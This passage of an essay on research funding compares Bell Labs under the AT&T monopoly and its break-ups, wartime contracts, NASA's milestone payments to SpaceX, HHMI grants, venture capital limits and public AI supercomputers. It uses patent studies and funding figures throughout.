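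Outside researchers need access to language models to check what the developers say about them. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce results from models whose workings are secret. Marciniak (2026) adds in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a provider's terms of service can determine what research people may do with its model, and that the provider can suspend their accounts. Free computing from a cloud company may also steer university researchers towards topics that suit its platform.

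Marciniak accepts that large firms can speed up innovation and make advanced tools widely available. He gives reasons to expect firms to steer research but doesn't measure the steering. Without the free computing, a university might have been unable to do the research at all. Open-weight models help, but a researcher who wants to study the most capable models still needs permission from a company with a financial interest in the result.

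## Long projects funded in other ways

A long project that companies don't fund needs another funder. The main alternatives differ in how much they can pay, how long they can wait, who picks the project and who gets the results.

| Funder | How much it can pay | How long it can wait | Who picks the project | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated telephone monopoly | Thousands of researchers at once | Decades, while the monopoly lasts | Company managers | The company, unless a government makes it share |
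| Government at war | Almost anything | Until the war ends | Scientists and the military | The state and its contractors |
| Government buying a service | Billions of dollars, in instalments | Several years | The agency sets the goal and the company picks the design | Mostly the company |
| Medical research foundation | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, across many scientists | Five years or more at a time | The scientist | Mostly the public, through published papers |
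| Venture capital fund | Up to billions of dollars | About ten years | Founders and fund managers | The company and its investors |

### How telephone customers paid for Bell Labs

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the US telephone network. Its Bell System included local telephone companies, a long-distance service, the equipment maker Western Electric and, from 1925, the research company Bell Labs.

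Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. The local companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, some of which went to basic research. Western Electric paid to develop particular products and added the cost to the price of the equipment it sold them. Customers paid for both through their telephone bills. If AT&T spent an extra $10 million on research and the regulators accepted the expense, it could charge customers $10 million more, so its shareholders lost nothing while they waited for results. *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010) quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who described this as, in effect, "a tax on Americans used to fund basic research".

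The money paid for Bell Labs. In 1950 it had 6,000 employees, a third of them professional scientists and engineers, who made up about 1% of all those in the country, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. They also worked out the idea of the cellular telephone in 1947, but Americans couldn't buy the service until 1983, and hardly any other private funder would have lasted those 36 years.

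AT&T's managers also decided which of the laboratory's inventions reached the public. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine that recorded calls on magnetic tape. AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop working on magnetic storage and kept the machine secret, because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. The historian Mark Clark later found Hickman's notebook and told the story in 1993. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes his conclusion that AT&T "actively discouraged its development and use by others". The 60 years in the title refers to how long the secret lasted. The public waited about two decades for the technology, since other companies were selling magnetic answering machines in the United States by 1953.

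*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) gives two more examples. AT&T took about seventy years to offer a telephone in any colour but black, and Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans. The mobile phone example is weaker, because American regulators spent years deciding which radio frequencies to release. But the answering machine is a clear case of a patient, well-funded company paying for an invention and then suppressing it to protect its main business.

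### Free licences in 1956

The American government sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep the company intact. The case ended in 1956 with a weaker settlement that barred AT&T from every industry except telecommunications and required it to license its existing patents for free. The requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country.

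To find out whether this helped other inventors, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received citations at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, by which time companies could have known that free licences were coming. Over five years, citations from other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, who cited Bell's patents 32% more, compared with about 6% more for large, old companies.

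There was no such increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a rival with free use of the patents could sell to almost nobody. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version, also finds a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

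Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later said the lawsuit had let the independent American chip industry "really get started". Bell's managers had paid to develop the transistor, but other people found many of its best uses.

A government couldn't repeat this too often. AT&T had already done the research when it lost the right to charge for it, and regulators still guaranteed its return. A company without that guarantee would spend less on its next laboratory if it expected to have to give away the results. (Even AT&T built on its own patents a little less after 1956, though other companies' gains were larger.)

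### The break-up of 1984

The government sued again in 1974 and won a break-up. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms, and kept the long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The new firms could buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, studied how the break-up affected American patenting. They compared technical fields in which Bell had held at least five patents before the lawsuit with similar fields where it had held fewer. Patenting followed the same path in both until the government announced the break-up in 1982, then grew faster in Bell's fields.

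| Effect of the break-up, 1982–1990 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All American patents in Bell's fields | up 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) |
| The same, without Bell's own patents | up 21% |
| Patents by Bell and its successor companies | down 24% |
| Bell's highly cited patents | up 37% |
| Number of different technical approaches in use | up 7% |

The 19% increase comes to about 1,065 more patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents by American inventors. Companies with no earlier patents filed 37% of the extra patents, and most of the rest came from firms that already knew the technology. These firms had the skill to compete with Western Electric but had lacked access to its customers.

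More patents don't always mean more inventions, since companies facing new competitors may just patent more of what they have. But research spending also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6% among telecommunications companies other than Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had kept rivals out by controlling oil transport. Patents in oil technology afterwards rose by about 15% compared with similar fields.

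The estimates for Bell itself are less reliable. To estimate what Bell would have done without the break-up, the study used a weighted average of other companies whose combined patents had followed Bell's before 1982. For total patents, the weights are 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, so IBM may have patented more freely afterwards. If so, part of Bell's estimated 24% fall reflects a rise in IBM's patents.

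This is the most direct evidence against the claim that breaking up a dominant firm sacrifices innovation, since a country could hardly have had a more valuable lab to lose than Bell Labs. But it doesn't show that every break-up would work. In this case, the government separated a network that every competitor needed from the businesses that used it, and capable competitors were ready. Schnitzer and Watzinger think a similar separation could help today if a technology company controls something its rivals need. Splitting a company into parts that each keep captive customers might achieve very little.

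### Did the country lose a great laboratory?

Many people who admire Bell Labs think its work depended on AT&T's monopoly. On the day of the break-up, the *New York Times* warned that the laboratory's funds might shrink and that it might turn to short-term products. Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012) also treats the monopoly's steady income as a large part of the laboratory's success. Once AT&T had to compete for customers, it could no longer add the cost of research to nearly every household's phone bill.

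The decline came slowly. AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion a year at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, an increase of nearly a fifth after inflation. In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent. Lucent nearly collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, and its successor stopped basic physics research in 2008.

A study of patents up to 1990 can't measure that loss. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes, but the scientists, equipment and habits behind it mostly dated from the monopoly. In 1989 the president of Bell Labs said the laboratory was turning ideas into products about 30% faster than before and had a greater sense of urgency. Customers would welcome that change, though a physicist with a fifteen-year project might not.

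But the break-up probably wasn't the only cause. IBM stayed intact and still cut its research sharply in the early 1990s, and Arora and his colleagues found that companies across American industry were withdrawing from science. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in *The Decline of Unfettered Research* (1995) that competition and the growth of knowledge elsewhere had made such laboratories less worthwhile for their owners. If so, AT&T might have kept its laboratory longer without the break-up, but only as long as regulators were willing to make telephone customers pay for it.

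The two views are partly about different things. The patents show that telecommunications as a whole became more inventive in the first few years. The admirers of Bell Labs worry that the country missed a few discoveries on the scale of the transistor, and no statistical method could estimate how many it missed.

### Research contracts in wartime

Governments have paid for more long projects than anyone else, but how long they will wait for results varies a great deal. During the Second World War, the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It spent more than $500 million on over 2,000 contracts with universities and companies. Its scientists and military advisers chose the problems, which included radar, mass production of penicillin and a fuse that set off a shell near its target. Contractors recovered their costs but made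 no profit, and many could keep the patents as long as the government could use the inventions.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, asked whether this spending had lasting effects. They traced the patents that came out of the contracts and compared places and technical fields that received a lot of the work with those that received little. Places with more wartime research went on to patent more in the same fields until at least the 1970s, and they also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. The office had closed in 1947, so Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted because inventors and companies gathered where others already were.

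Bush's office chose strong universities, and some of those places might have grown quickly anyway. The contracts are also better evidence of what a government can do quickly than of its willingness to wait for results. Radar and penicillin were both known before the contracts began, and the office wanted results it could use before the war ended.

In peacetime, governments can drop long projects as suddenly as companies can, and a new president can endanger a project as much as a new chief executive can. The Department of Energy dropped its EUV programme in the 1990s, and a consortium of chipmakers had to take over. In early 2025, the Trump administration took under 40 days to end about 700 grants, worth $1.8 billion in total, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

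### How NASA helped a small rocket company

A government can also pay for a result and leave the company to work out how to achieve it. DARPA did this cheaply with prizes for driverless cars. NASA did it on a larger scale when it needed a way to carry cargo to the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired.

NASA had usually repaid contractors for their costs and added a fee, so a company that overspent lost little. In 2006 NASA offered SpaceX up to $278 million, later raised to $396 million, in fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones. SpaceX was four years old, had a few hundred employees and had never reached orbit. Its founder, Elon Musk, had put in about $100 million. Its first three launches failed, and it was almost out of money when the fourth succeeded in September 2008. That December NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6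 billion. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in 2012.

NASA later checked SpaceX's accounts and found that the company had spent about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket and its smaller predecessor. Using its cost model, NASA had estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost about $4 billion if the agency had developed it in the traditional way, and $1.7 billion if a company had developed it commercially.

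Fixed payments also made it easier for NASA to stop funding a company. In 2006 NASA chose a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, and offered it $207 million. The company failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended the agreement the next year after paying only $32 million. NASA made its partners find some of the money elsewhere and had more than one partner, so it avoided the problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described for rich funders.

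NASA's contracts for carrying astronauts let us compare a small firm with a giant. In 2014 NASA promised $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for the same job. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing had far more money and experience, but it took four years longer, and its capsule had so many faults that NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. Boeing lost about $2 billion on the work.

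The United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2020) argues more generally that a government can help start-ups in difficult technologies by paying for early experiments, which reduces the technical risk, or by promising to be a customer, which reduces the risk that nobody will buy. SpaceX received both kinds of help. However, the method works only when the agency can describe what it wants. NASA could specify a delivery of cargo to a space station, and engineers had been building rockets for decades, but nobody in 1935 could have described the transistor well enough to write a useful fixed-price contract for it.

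### Grants that tolerate failure

Scientists who don't yet know what they will find need a different kind of support. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammal cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. When he applied again four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine.

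*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story. The study tests Manso's theory on working scientists by comparing ordinary NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation.

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | three to five years | five years, usually renewed at least once |
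| What it pays for | a project planned in advance | a scientist, who can change direction |
| Early failure | likely to end the funding | the first review is lenient |
| If the funder stops | funding ends | two more years of reduced support |

HHMI appoints very good scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. The study compared changes in the output of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with changes in the output of 393 winners of prizes for young researchers in the same fields. It gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier papers, funding and careers made them seem likely choices for HHMI.

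HHMI scientists' output of papers rose by 39% more than the comparison group's, and their output of papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 97% more. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and further from their own earlier work. The extra failures are important evidence that the funding affected their work, because we wouldn't expect more failures if HHMI had merely picked the best people.

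For three years after the appointments, the two groups' results were nearly the same. The gains appeared only after four or five years, so a funder that reviewed the scientists after three would have seen little benefit from the extra freedom.

HHMI scientists got more money as well as more freedom, which is a serious problem for the comparison. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. They also can't rule out that HHMI's judges are good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge, "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that the method would work for many more scientists, since HHMI funds a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that it would scale.

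HHMI can wait for results because it has no customers or shareholders and is funded by an endowment, much of which came from the sale of Hughes Aircraft in 1985. But it was spending nearly $700 million a year when the NIH was spending $28 billion, and a foundation of that size could not build a chip factory. OpenAI's founders faced the same limit when their nonprofit needed billions of dollars for computing.

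### Venture capital and the ten-year fund

The ten-year limit on venture capital funds comes from their agreements with the pension funds, universities and other investors who supply the money. A fund's managers buy stakes in young companies during the first few years and spend the rest helping those companies grow and selling the stakes. The managers normally receive a yearly fee and about a fifth of the profit.

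Delay lowers such a fund's annual return. An investment that triples in five years earns about 25% a year, but one that takes fifteen years to triple earns less than 8%. To earn the same annual return over fifteen years as the first investment, it would have to grow 27-fold.

Barrot compared investments made at different points in a fund's life and found that funds with more years left chose younger companies. Those companies went on to add significantly more patents than companies backed by funds with less time.

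Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, call venture capital's record remarkable. Well under 1% of new American companies get venture capital, yet nearly half of those that later go public had it. But Lerner and Nanda argue that it suits only a narrow range of technologies, mostly software and some areas of medicine, and that a few investors decide where much of the money goes.

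The cost of finding out whether an idea works explains a lot of this. Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a 10% chance of success and would then be worth $500 million. A fund that had to pay for everything in advance would lose $50 million on average. If a $2 million test could show whether the idea works, the fund would pay the other $98 million only after a good result, and would gain about $38 million on average. If the test cost $50 million, the fund would lose $5 million on average. A software company can often test a product for very little, while a company with a new kind of steel or reactor may have to build most of a plant first.

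Nevertheless, venture investors can now fund much larger projects. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that American venture deals totaled $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 30% more than in all of 2025. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in one round, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026). That is more than four times all the equity Waymo has raised.

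Very few companies can raise such sums, though. AI companies took $355.9 billion of the half-year total, which left about $57 billion for all other companies. Megadeals, which are rounds of $100 million or more, took 87.5% of US venture dollars (The Next Web, 2026). In the first quarter, five companies received $195.6 billion, and five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money promised to funds, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a report by a data company and the industry's American association. Funding was also concentrated in 2025, when half of the money went into 0.05% of the deals. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) calls the totals "a bit misleading" for this reason.

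Much of this money comes from giant companies rather than traditional venture capital funds. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised most of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, and Amazon and Google had long been Anthropic's largest shareholders. When giant companies supply the cash, a private round is partly another way for them to fund the project, although the start-up's managers keep more control than they would inside one of those companies.

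With the large rounds, the amount private investors will put into a company has grown much more than the time they will wait for a first sign of success. OpenAI and Anthropic already had products with rapidly growing sales in 2026. Investors can sometimes get around the ten-year limit, as SpaceX's did. The company stayed private from 2002 until 2026, but its early backers could sell their shares to other private investors in the meantime. This works only when new investors are eager to own the company. Most funds are still waiting to get their money out. Even after SpaceX's listing, the companies that venture investors still held were worth more than all those they had sold or listed since 2016 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). A fund still waiting for its money has good reason to avoid another fifteen-year project.

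### Public computers for AI

Several governments now provide computers so that university researchers can study AI without asking a company for permission. In 2023 an official American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller trial in January 2024 and has used it to support hundreds of projects. The trial depends partly on gifts from industry, including $30 million in computing and support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent version, offering the operator up to $35 million over five years.

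Europe has built more. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025, has about 5,400. By late 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers. The EU also plans to raise €20 billion, much of it from private investors, for up to five centres with about 100,000 chips each.

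The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 equals about $2.3 billion a day. The table compares the public programmes with that daily figure, using approximate exchange rates.

| Programme | Cost | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | about 3 hours |
| JUPITER | €500 million | about 6 hours |
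| National AI Research Resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion | a little over a day |
| Planned European centres | €20 billion | about 10 days |

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the companies use most of their computers to serve customers, which a public laboratory doesn't need to do. In about five days, JUPITER's 24,000 chips could supply as many hours of chip time as DeepSeek used to train V3. But climate scientists, physicists and many others also use the machine, so no group can expect to have all of it.

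Swiss public universities have already trained a large language model on a national supercomputer. The model, Apertus, which they released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, that took about 20 times as much computing as GPT-3 and about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. The universities published the model, the training method and the data sources, so anyone can check how they made it. Apertus was still clearly weaker than DeepSeek's model, partly because its developers left out text whose owners had objected to its use. DeepSeek also had more efficient methods and a team that had worked on little besides language models for years. A government that wants a public alternative to the companies' models would have to pay for a team like that as well as for the chips.
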